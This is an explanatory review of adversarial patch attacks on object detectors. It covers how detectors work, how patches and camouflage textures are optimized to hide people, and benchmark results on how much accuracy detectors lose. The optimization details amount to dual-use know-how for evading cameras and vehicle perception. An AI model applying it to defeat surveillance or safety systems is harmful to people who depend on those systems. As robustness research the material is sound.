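# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors and the effect of pre-training data

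## What are object detectors, pre-training and adversarial patches?

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras, farm robots and factory inspection lines use object detectors. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to cause errors in a neural network, then printed or pasted into a scene. A patch aimed at a detector makes it miss an object or report one that is not there. Most developers build a detector from weights that someone else has pre-trained on a large public dataset, and their choice of weights may change how easily a patch works.

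### The parts of a detector

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes how detectors are usually divided into a backbone and a detection head. The backbone turns the image into features, a coarse grid with a long list of numbers at each position. A typical backbone shrinks an 800 by 800 pixel image to a 25 by 25 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The detection head turns these features into boxes and class labels. Many designs add a "neck" in between, which mixes features from several resolutions and is one of the detection-specific parts. Engineers develop backbones and heads largely separately, so many different detectors use the same backbone, such as the 50-layer ResNet-50.

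Detectors differ mainly in what happens after the backbone. Faster R-CNN, introduced by Ren, He and colleagues (2015), works in two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the feature grid and considers nine reference boxes, called anchors or priors, at every position, in three sizes and three shapes. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class. A 1000 by 600 image yields roughly 20,000 candidate boxes. The second stage takes the highest-scoring ones, classifies their contents and adjusts their edges.

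One-stage detectors skip the separate proposal step. The first YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), lays a 7 by 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, along with class probabilities for each cell. A box's final score is its confidence multiplied by the class probability, so a low value for either is enough to prevent a detection. Later YOLO versions adopted anchors, but YOLOv8 and its successors dropped them and predict boxes directly at each grid point.

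DETR, the detection transformer that Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), has no anchors. It feeds the backbone's features to a transformer, a network whose attention layers relate every position in the image to every other. Each of a fixed set of learned inputs, called object queries, produces either one box or "no object". *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reports 100 queries for COCO, a standard detection dataset. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query, and the network is penalized for any duplicate.

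According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), the two larger YOLO27 models of 2026 also use object queries, and the largest takes about 2.3 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card. Patch research lags well behind these models. The newest of the eleven detectors attacked in the benchmark from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was YOLOv7, from 2022.

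### Why one object means many boxes

Many of the thousands of candidate boxes will cover the same person, so detectors of the first two designs finish with non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the most confident box, discards every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Ren and colleagues also apply it between the two stages, which cuts the candidates to about 2,000.

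This clean-up step makes a detector harder to attack, as *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains. Suppose three boxes cover a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82. Without an attack, the first box survives and suppresses the other two. If a patch lowers the first box's confidence to 0.10, the second survives instead and the detector still finds the pedestrian. To hide the person, the patch has to lower the confidence of every overlapping candidate at once, and in practice there are hundreds or thousands of them, at different positions, sizes and shapes. An image classifier is much easier to fool because it gives only one answer per picture.

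Detectors without non-maximum suppression have a different number of candidate detections, but hiding an object from them probably still requires suppressing every candidate that could detect it. In theory, any of DETR's hundred queries could detect the pedestrian, so the patch must make all of them output "no object" or something else. Making a detector report an object that isn't there is easier in this respect, because it takes only one confident candidate.

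### How researchers score a detector

A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a hit. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cap B_{\text{true}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cup B_{\text{true}})}$$

Suppose a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

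Average precision (AP) then summarises a whole ranked list of detections. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. Imagine a test set with four people in it, for which a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
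| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each newly found person raises recall by 0.25. AP is the sum of these increases, each multiplied by the highest precision at that recall or above: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. The detector never finds the fourth person, who therefore adds nothing to the sum.

If a patch on the second person removes the 0.90 detection altogether, AP drops to 0.42. If the patch only lowers the detection's score to 0.50, AP barely changes, to 0.63, because the box is still in the list. A camera system that ignores everything below 0.55 would lose the person in both cases. Some papers therefore report a success rate at a fixed threshold, either instead of AP or, like Wu and colleagues, alongside it. The success rate is easier to interpret, but somebody has to pick the threshold by hand.

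AP has several variants that are not interchangeable. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The main COCO score is much stricter because it averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, Padilla, Netto and da Silva list YOLOv3 at 57.9 per cent on AP50 and 33.0 per cent on the COCO score. They also compute AP for one set of 24 detections using two accepted ways of smoothing the precision curve, and get 26.84 and 24.56 per cent. A gap of two points between two papers can therefore come from the smoothing method alone. For several classes, mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average of their AP values.

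### Where the weights come from

Detector training usually begins by teaching the backbone to classify photographs from ImageNet, a task that involves no boxes. ImageNet grew to more than 14 million labelled images, but the relevant part here is ImageNet-1k, the subset made for the yearly recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists the subset as having 1,000 classes, over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

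Redmon and colleagues spent about a week pre-training the first 20 layers of YOLO on ImageNet. They then added six layers with random weights and trained the network for detection. Ren and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights, which they already called standard practice in 2015.

Detectors differ in how much detection training then changes the backbone. With one of their backbones, Ren and colleagues left the earliest layers untouched to save memory, so those layers have exactly the same weights in the finished detector as they had after ImageNet training. Carion and colleagues trained all of DETR but set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the transformer's. In both designs, much of what the backbone learned from ImageNet can remain in the detector, possibly along with any weaknesses from that training.

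The second step is detection training, most often on COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 images of everyday scenes and had crowd workers outline 2.5 million objects. They looked for cluttered scenes rather than pictures of a single object, and the images average 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet. Their paper lists 91 object types, but the COCO detection contest uses 80. The commonly used 2017 version has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images.

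Users whose objects or cameras differ from COCO's add a third step, fine-tuning. For example, a company that wants to find forklifts in its own warehouse may have only a few thousand labelled pictures. It downloads a detector already trained on COCO and trains it further on those pictures, either keeping the backbone frozen or updating every layer. Extra data from elsewhere can help a good deal. When Ren and colleagues added COCO to the training data for a smaller benchmark, PASCAL VOC, mAP on the VOC 2007 test rose from 73.2 to 78.8 per cent.

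PASCAL VOC is the older detection benchmark, with 20 classes. Lin and colleagues count 11,000 images and 27,000 boxes in it. Studies now usually train on the 2007 and 2012 editions combined, a total of 16,551 images, and test on the 4,952 images of the 2007 test set. Its small size suits experiments that train many detectors, such as comparisons of starting weights.

INRIA Person is a small set of pedestrian photographs from 2005. By Zheng and colleagues' count, it and COCO are the main datasets for research on patch attacks and defences. Researchers mostly use INRIA Person to compute and test patches, and much less often to train detectors. *DisPatch* (2025), a typical example, proposes a defence and uses YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR detectors trained on COCO, with patches computed from INRIA Person's training images.

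"Training data" can mean several things in a single patch experiment. Researchers may pre-train the backbone on ImageNet, train the whole detector on COCO, fine-tune it on a private collection, and optimize the patch on INRIA. A finding about one of these datasets may not hold for the others. For example, if a patch still works on photographs from a new dataset, we still know little about how it would affect a detector that began from different weights.

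### Patches and the people who make them

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). Researchers had known for some years that tiny changes spread over a whole image could make a classifier fail, but this paper considered an attacker who did not care about being noticed. The team computed a garish round sticker meant to make image classifiers output "toaster". A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the printed sticker was beside the fruit. The sticker was not specific to one picture or position, so anybody could print a copy and use it without knowing the scene in advance.

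Their experiment also included a control, as good patch studies have done since. They pasted in a picture of a real toaster at the same sizes, and it fooled the classifiers far less often than the computed patch. Detector studies need a control because covering part of a person with anything makes the person harder to detect. The usual control patch is a plain grey rectangle.

Brown and colleagues attacked only classifiers. They expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster and treat the rest of the image as before. Wu and colleagues mention attacks with stronger effects than this. DPatch, a later attack, makes detectors misclassify objects that the patch does not touch, and printed patches prevent the detector YOLOv2 from detecting the person carrying them.

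The older kind of attack, the l∞ perturbation, changes every pixel a little. If $x$ is the image and $\delta$ the change, the attacker submits $x + \delta$ under the condition that no single value in $\delta$ exceeds a small limit. Li and colleagues use a limit of 8 on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly see. A patch follows the opposite rule:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

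Here the mask $m$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $p$ is the pattern. The attacker changes only the pixels inside the patch but can give them any colours, and finds these by adjusting $p$ step by step using a detector's scores.

An l∞ attacker must control the exact pixels that reach the network, whereas a patch attacker only has to print the patch and place it in view of the camera. Protection against one attack does not imply protection against the other, as Brown and colleagues warned. Much of the evidence on robust backbones (backbones hardened against attack during pre-training) comes from l∞ tests, including the main experiments of Li and colleagues, so it is only indirect evidence about patches.

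A patch attack on a detector can have one of two goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, typically a person with the patch on their chest. An appearing attack, which some papers call a "creating" attack, makes the detector report an object that isn't there. Zheng and colleagues cover both in their benchmark, but their main results concern hiding, as does most of the literature.

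An attacker's knowledge of the target model matters as much as their goal. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can calculate directly how each pixel of the patch affects its output. In a black-box attack, they lack the weights, so they usually compute the patch on a substitute model, hoping that it will transfer, meaning that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested both cases. For the black-box case, they computed a patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth.

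A fine-tuned detector does not fit neatly into either category. Its final weights may be secret, but the weights it started from are often publicly available, and an attacker who guesses which ones were used can compute a patch on them. Wu and colleagues call such partial knowledge "grey box". How well the patch works against the fine-tuned detector depends on how much fine-tuning changed the weights.

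## How is a patch that fools a detector computed?

Computing a patch is much like training a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. A white-box attacker instead keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels to reduce a loss that is high while the detector still works. Both processes use the gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights or pixels so that the loss falls fastest.

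### The optimization loop

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed the first printable patch for hiding people from a detector, YOLOv2. They first ran the detector on ordinary photographs to find the people in them, then repeated the following steps with different photographs each time. They randomly changed the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast, added noise, and pasted it onto every person at a fixed place relative to the person's bounding box. They ran the detector on the altered photographs and computed a loss from the scores it still gave to people. They then computed the gradient of this loss back through the detector and the pasting step, and an optimizer used it to change every patch pixel slightly to reduce the loss.

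Attackers can compute a gradient for the patch's pixels only if every step from the patch to the detector's output is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a pixel causes a smooth, calculable change in that output. Printing and photographing the patch is not differentiable, so attackers simulate the printer and camera with simple, differentiable image operations.

The photographs need no human labels, because the detector supplies the boxes. Wu and colleagues do the same with 10,000 COCO images that contain people. In both studies, a single patch has to work on all the photographs and on new ones, because a printed pattern can't change from one video frame to the next.

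### The objective and its penalties

Most of these attacks are variations on one objective:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\left[L_{\text{det}}(R_\theta(I,P))\right] + \gamma \, TV(P)$$

$P$ is the patch, $I$ is a random training image and $\theta$ is a random transformation. $R_\theta(I,P)$ is the image after the attacker pastes the transformed patch onto it. The detection loss $L_{\text{det}}$ is high when the detector still finds the people, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and transformations. The last term is a smoothness penalty with weight $\gamma$.

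Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this averaging, called "expectation over transformation", in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) because earlier adversarial images had stopped working when the angle or viewpoint changed. Suppose one patch has a loss of 0 upright and 10 tilted, while another has a loss of 2 in both positions. An attacker who optimizes only for the upright position chooses the first. If both positions are equally likely, the average losses are 5 and 2, so an attacker who optimizes the average chooses the second. The optimizer cannot try every transformation, so it draws new random ones at each step and approximates the average over many steps.

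The method can be used with different types of attack, including those that do not involve patches. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes it as an addition to other optimization methods. However, the method prepares a patch only for the changes that the attacker included. Rotation and scaling do not cover the folds in a T-shirt, for example, so Wu and colleagues also try thin-plate-spline warps, which bend an image smoothly like a sheet of rubber.

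The smoothness penalty is the total variation of the patch, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(P) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d_{\text{right}}^2 + d_{\text{below}}^2}$$

For each pixel, $d_{\text{right}}$ is the difference from its right-hand neighbour and $d_{\text{below}}$ the difference from the pixel below. Along a single row, the total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours, so a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages speckle much more than it discourages a few clean edges. Thys and colleagues use it to avoid noisy patterns. Wu and colleagues use it because they shrink a high-resolution patch to fit each person, and some of its pixels rarely influence the shrunken copy. Without a penalty, those pixels would roughly keep their random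 starting values. Wu and colleagues keep $\gamma$ small so that the smoothing does not visibly distort the patch.

Thys and colleagues add a third term for printability, since a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can. For each pixel $p$ of the patch, it measures the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

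The sum is zero if the printer can produce every colour in the patch. Wu and colleagues omit this term from their objective, so it is not essential.

### Why the loss counts every box

The detection loss is where attacks on detectors differ most from attacks on classifiers. Wu and colleagues define it over all the candidate boxes $i$ that the detector considers:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,I} \sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P)) + 1,\; 0\}^2$$

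$S_i$ is the raw score of candidate $i$, before any conversion to a confidence between 0 and 1. A positive score means that the detector sees an object there and a negative score means that it does not. For a two-stage detector the score measures objectness, and for a one-stage detector it measures the strength of the "person" class. Here is the loss for one imaginary image with only three candidates, all on the same person:

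| Scores | Calculation | Loss | Person detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5, −1.5 | 3² + 1.5² + 0 | 11.25 | yes |
| −1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0 + 1.5² + 0 | 2.25 | yes |
| −0.5, −1.2, −1.5 | 0.5² + 0 + 0 | 0.25 | no |

In the second row, the patch has fully suppressed the strongest candidate and the loss has dropped by 80 per cent, but the detector still finds the person through the box with a score of 0.5. It misses the person only in the third row, where all three scores are negative. Minimizing the sum keeps changing the patch until every candidate is suppressed.

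The square makes the optimizer push hardest on the highest scores. In the first row, the slope is 6 for the first box, 3 for the second and 0 for the third. The +1 creates a safety margin, so a score of −0.5 still adds to the loss even though the detector already ignores that box. Scores below −1 add nothing. Wu and colleagues chose this cut-off to avoid using the patch's limited capacity on boxes that are in no danger of being detected.

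Researchers have to judge a finished patch by its effect on detections, because the loss can be high even when the detector reports nobody. For example, a hundred candidates with a score of −0.2 each would produce no detections but give a loss of 64, far more than in the first row.

Thys and colleagues use a simpler loss, the highest objectness score in the image. In the first row of the table, only the 2.0 would count. Once that score falls below 0.5, the second box has the highest score, and the optimizer starts lowering that one. This loss also ends up suppressing every box, but one at a time.

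They also tested which score a patch should lower. YOLOv2 gives each candidate an objectness score and a separate score for each class, and an attacker can try to lower either or both. At a fixed confidence threshold, the detector still found 87 per cent of people who carried a control patch of random noise. It found 78 per cent when the patch was computed to lower the "person" score alone, 39 per cent when it was computed to lower the product of the two scores, and 26 per cent when it was computed to lower objectness alone. Attacks on the class score tend to make the detector report a different class instead of no object. One patch computed to lower the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

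Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, found instead that the product worked better than objectness alone. They attacked other detectors, using natural-looking patches and no gradients, so the best choice probably depends on the rest of the set-up. DETR has no separate objectness score, so an attack on it has to work through the class scores.

### Patches beside an object and on top of it

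Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, began by pasting the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues into a street scene. Faster R-CNN still recognized every object. They attributed this to the detector's many candidate regions, and concluded that a patch must disturb both the boxes and the class labels. Their own patch, DPatch, therefore uses the detector's complete training loss $L$, which covers both. They describe two versions:

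$$\hat{P}_u = \arg\max_P \mathbb{E}_{I,s}\left[L(A(I,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})\right]$$

$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \mathbb{E}_{I,s}\left[L(A(I,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\right]$$

$A(I,s,P)$ is the image with the patch pasted at position $s$. The untargeted version of the attack makes the detector's output differ as much as possible from the true labels $\hat{y}$ and boxes $\hat{B}$. In the targeted version, the attacker sets a target output in which the patch is the only object, with its own outline as the box $B_t$ and a chosen label $y_t$, such as "tv". If this works, the detector reports a television that isn't there and misses everything else, so the attack is both an appearing attack and a hiding attack.

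The class loss and the box loss do not always fall together. When Liu and colleagues computed a "bike" patch against a detector with frozen weights, the class loss was close to zero after about 100,000 steps, but the box loss was still fairly high after 200,000. The patch made the detector report a bike but not in the right place, which is enough to ruin its output.

DPatch is a small square, placed by default in the top left corner of the image, where it rarely covers an object. Its effect on distant objects must come from how the network processes the whole image. Thys and colleagues put their patch on the person instead, which is why they needed the noise patch as a control. People are also harder to attack than the stop signs targeted earlier, because stop signs all have the same shape and colours and an obvious place for a sticker.

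### Patches that look natural

The patches described so far are garish, and a guard might notice them even if the camera system does not. One remedy is to stop adjusting pixels directly and let an image generator draw the patch. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, use a GAN (generative adversarial network), a generator that has learned to produce realistic pictures by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image $G(z)$. The attacker leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts only $z$:

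$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\left[L_{\text{det}}(R_\theta(I,G(z)))\right] + \lambda \, TV(G(z)), \quad |z_k| \le \tau \text{ for every } k$$

The limit $\tau$ matters because the generator was trained mostly on latent vectors with small entries. Larger entries give the attacker more freedom but produce stranger pictures. For BigGAN, one of the generators Hu and colleagues used, the vector has 120 entries, while the 128 by 128 pixel image it produces has 49,152 colour values. Having so few values to adjust makes the patch less effective. When Hu and colleagues compared their dog-like patches with the older, uglier patch of Thys and colleagues, the older patch weakened all six detectors more.

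BigGAN was itself trained on ImageNet, so this kind of attack involves a pre-trained generator as well as the detector's separately pre-trained backbone. The generator's pre-training limits what the patch can look like.

*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) compares a ready-made generator with one trained together with the patch. The patch also had the harder task of suppressing detection of nearby objects as well as the one beneath it. Joint training produced either realistic flowers with a weak effect or stronger patches that no longer looked like flowers. The ready-made generators did better, producing patches about as effective as ordinary ones. Much of this comparison rests on a single COCO photograph, so it gives only a rough idea of how the two methods compare.

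A short latent vector also makes an attack without gradients practical. Lapid and colleagues search over 128 latent numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values. At each step they try several random changes to the vector, measure how each one affects the detector's output, and move towards the versions that lowered the loss. This black-box attack needs the detector's outputs but not its weights, and it does not depend on transfer from another model.

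In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which creates an image from a text description by removing noise in steps. In every cycle, they add noise to the current patch, about halfway to pure noise, and the model removes it using the same description. They then paste the result onto people and compute the loss as before. The gradient changes the patch to fool the detector, and the repeated noise removal moves it back towards an image that fits the text. When they tested the parts of their method, they found that the text was crucial for keeping the patch natural.

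### Textures that cover clothing

When someone wearing a patch on their chest turns, the camera captures only part of the patch, or none. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem. Covering a garment with copies of an ordinary patch helps only a little, because the camera then captures pieces of several copies. In their test, the whole patch of Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv2's AP from 1.000 to 0.352, while random crops from a tiling of the same patch cut it only to 0.827.

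Their alternative, AdvTexture, requires every local piece of the cloth to fool the detector on its own. They first train a generator made entirely of convolutions, which apply the same rule at every position and so can produce cloth of any size. An extra term in its objective rewards it for turning different latent inputs into different patterns. They then freeze the generator and optimize a small latent pattern whose left edge continues into its right edge and its top into its bottom. Repeating this pattern gives a seamless texture. Random crops from it brought AP down to 0.362, almost as low as the whole patch did.

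AdvTexture is as conspicuous as the patches it replaced. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvCaT, a texture that imitates military camouflage. It uses a few fixed colours, each with a set of control points, and a pixel is most likely to take the colour of the nearest control point. Moving the points changes the shapes of the blotches. Choosing one colour out of several is not a smooth operation, so during optimization the method uses a gradual blend that can come arbitrarily close to a single colour. It optimizes the positions of the points, and part of the randomness in the colour choice, by rendering a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers from many angles. A panel of 93 people rated one AdvCaT shirt 4.89 on a naturalness scale from 1 to 7, and rated two ordinary shirts 5.05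 and 6.08.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage from a grid of small tiles and optimized both the tiles and their arrangement. They tested it in simulation on ten detectors, including YOLO26, which is much newer than the models in most patch studies.

These methods differ in what the attacker adjusts and in which scores the loss lowers:

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | What the loss lowers |
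|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | patch pixels | every candidate score above −1 |
| Thys and colleagues | patch pixels | the highest objectness score |
| Liu and colleagues (targeted DPatch) | patch pixels | the training loss, with the patch as the only object |
| Hu and colleagues (GAN) | latent vector | the highest product of objectness and "person" score |
| Lin and colleagues (diffusion) | latent image | the highest product of objectness and "person" score |
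| Hu and colleagues (AdvTexture) | generator, then latent pattern | the average confidence of the boxes |
| Hu and colleagues (AdvCaT) | control points and colour choice | the "person" score of the box that best matches the true one |
| Wang and colleagues (AdvTiles) | tiles and their layout | the same as AdvCaT |

Researchers draw the line between patches and textures in slightly different places. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats a texture as a separate threat because it covers most of an object's surface, whereas a patch stays within a fixed region. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) points out that AdvTexture, despite its name, optimizes patches and repeats them across the cloth. AdvCaT and AdvTiles are textures in the fuller sense because their optimization includes the shape of the body and the clothes.

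The AdvCaT study also shows that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on how "hidden" is defined. In simulation against Faster R-CNN, when a person counted as hidden if no predicted box had an IoU of 0.5 or more with the true box, AdvTexture succeeded in 99.98 per cent of cases and AdvCaT in 99.52 per cent. When the threshold was lowered to 0.1, AdvCaT still succeeded in 99.21 per cent of cases, but AdvTexture in only 21.73 per cent. Faster R-CNN had often detected the person in AdvTexture but drawn far too large a box, so a surveillance system would probably still have raised the alarm.

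### How size, position and chance affect a patch

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, varied the settings of one attack on YOLOv3 with COCO images. Their patch does not have to touch any object and is meant to suppress every detection in the picture. The loss is the average objectness score over all candidates, with negative scores set to zero. They measure success against a control, a plain white patch of the same size in the same place:

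$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{objects detected with the adversarial patch}}{\text{objects detected with the white patch}}\right)$$

If the detector finds eight objects in an image with the white patch and two with the adversarial patch, that image scores 0.75. Objects that the patch covers are missing from both counts, so they do not inflate the result.

Larger patches worked better, up to a point. On images of 416 by 416 pixels, patches less than 60 pixels wide stayed below 50 per cent, while a patch 100 pixels wide, or 5.8 per cent of the image, exceeded 90 per cent. Increasing the size further added little. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used only eight test images for this comparison, so the trend is believable but the exact figures are not very reliable. They ran the position and seed experiments on the 5,000 COCO validation images.

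A patch kept in the centre of the image throughout optimization reached 95 per cent when tested in exactly that spot, but moving it by as little as one pixel reduced this to around 18 per cent. The pattern depended on its precise alignment with the detector's grid of features, or on something equally fragile. Using random positions during optimization gave 72.1 per cent at random test positions. This illustrates the effect of expectation over transformation, which makes the patch work almost anywhere but reduces its best-case strength. Starting in the centre and gradually widening the range of positions gave 68.3 per cent.

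Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried starting the patch as black, white, grey and two kinds of random noise, and the results were similar, although one kind of noise reached them sooner. Papers often call this choice "initialization", a word they also use for a detector's starting weights. The attacker chooses the starting pixels, which affect only the search for a patch, while the developer chooses the starting weights before training the detector, and these may affect the detector that the patch has to fool. The study used the same YOLOv3 weights for every patch, so it provides no evidence on whether starting weights matter.

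The study gives an idea of how much the results depend on chance. Ten runs with identical settings and different random seeds differed by up to 3.75 percentage points, even after averaging over the last five rounds of each run. Some of the differences it reports are smaller than that. For example, using a different random position for each image in a batch, instead of one position for the whole batch, raised the average from 72.1 to 73.5 per cent over five runs each, which could easily be luck. Likewise, if a researcher computes one patch for each of several detectors with different starting weights and the results differ by two or three points, the random seed alone could explain the gap.

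## How much accuracy do detectors trained on benchmark datasets lose?

Detectors usually lose most of their accuracy on people when the attacker has their weights. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven detectors without any defence. The average AP50 for people fell by almost 62 points, from 92.70 on clean images to 30.74 with hiding patches.

For this test, Zheng and colleagues picked 1,000 images of people at random from the test sets of INRIA Person and COCO, fitted them to 416 by 416 pixels, and pasted a patch onto every labelled person. They tested each detector against patches computed with its own weights.

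| Detector | Clean AP50 | AP50 with patches | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 92.23 | 4.56 | 87.67 |
| CenterNet | 92.10 | 14.66 | 77.44 |
| RetinaNet | 96.03 | 25.84 | 70.19 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 28.40 | 68.47 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20 | 28.89 | 68.31 |
| SSD | 81.28 | 16.59 | 64.69 |
| YOLOv2 | 82.19 | 21.73 | 60.46 |
| YOLOv4 | 94.36 | 39.97 | 54.39 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 46.37 | 50.55 |
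| YOLOv5 | 94.90 | 46.03 | 48.87 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 65.14 | 30.44 |
| Mean | 92.70 | 30.74 | 61.96 |

Deformable DETR, a variant of DETR in which each query attends to only a few points of the image, lost nearly all of its score. YOLOv7 lost about a third. Drops measured in points can mislead when the clean scores differ. SSD, a one-stage detector from 2016, lost fewer points than Mask R-CNN but a larger share of its clean score (80 per cent, compared with 70 per cent).

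The clean scores are also far above YOLOv3's AP50 of 57.9 over all COCO classes. Finding the people in these images is evidently much easier than the full COCO task, and accuracy might drop by a different amount on harder images.

The kind of patch matters about as much as the detector. The patch by Thys and colleagues reduced average AP50 to 33.89. A refinement of it from *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 36.57, and AdvTexture to 44.41. The natural-looking patches were much weaker, with an average AP50 of 71.23 under the diffusion patches by Lin and colleagues and 73.48 under the GAN patches by Hu and colleagues. These five scores are comparable only with one another, because they can't come from the same set of tests as the table above. Zheng and colleagues ran eight attacks on all eleven detectors, and even if the other three had reduced AP50 to zero, the mean would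 be 32.4, still above the table's 30.74.

Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack, pasting a patch meant to look like a "person" to YOLOv2 at random places in images without people. They counted the patch as the object to find, so here a higher score means a stronger attack. YOLOv2 reached an AP50 of 35.43. The attack is therefore much less reliable than the best hiding attacks, although an attacker may need only one false alarm.

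### The first results

Liu and colleagues tested DPatch on PASCAL VOC 2007. An untargeted patch of 40 by 40 pixels in the corner of the image cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 2.90, and a 20 by 20 pixel patch targeting the "tv" class cut it to 0.98. For YOLO they report a fall from 65.70 to 0, though their scores for the individual classes average 3.4. The target class made a large difference. After the same number of optimization steps, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 0.38 with a "cow" patch and 33.50 with a "boat" patch.

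On the INRIA dataset, at a confidence threshold of 0.4, Thys and colleagues' best patch reduced YOLOv2's recall to 26 per cent, and random noise reduced it to 87 per cent. They used the detector's output on the clean images as the true labels, so clean recall was 100 per cent by definition. Covering people with noise thus accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost with the best patch.

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) found that Liu and colleagues had not limited DPatch's pixels to valid colour values, so no screen or printer could reproduce the patch. Lee and Kolter attacked YOLOv3, trained on COCO, with patches 80 to 120 pixels wide on 416 by 416 images, placing them at random positions and varying their angle and brightness. With valid colours, DPatch cut the detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 55.4 to 39.6, and their own patch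 cut it to 13.8. These scores include even very unconfident detections. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, which is more typical of live use, their patch cut mAP from 40.9 to 7.2.

Without the colour limit, their copy of DPatch had reduced mAP to 9.21. That test also kept the patch at a fixed size in the top left corner, so the colour limit may not explain the whole difference.

Lee and Kolter attribute DPatch's weakness to its loss function. The patch is the only object in the target output, and it lies in one cell of YOLO's grid. The loss is therefore low once YOLO detects the patch, even if it still detects everything else. Their attack instead maximizes the training loss for the true objects, so every grid cell that overlaps one contributes to the loss.

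### How a patch affects objects it doesn't touch

Lee and Kolter's patch mostly affects objects away from it, but because it is placed at random, it sometimes overlaps one. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC with a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top left corner, covering less than 6 per cent of the image. They used only images in which this patch overlapped no object of the target class. They also ignored false detections at the patch, because these can lower mAP even when the detector still finds every real object.

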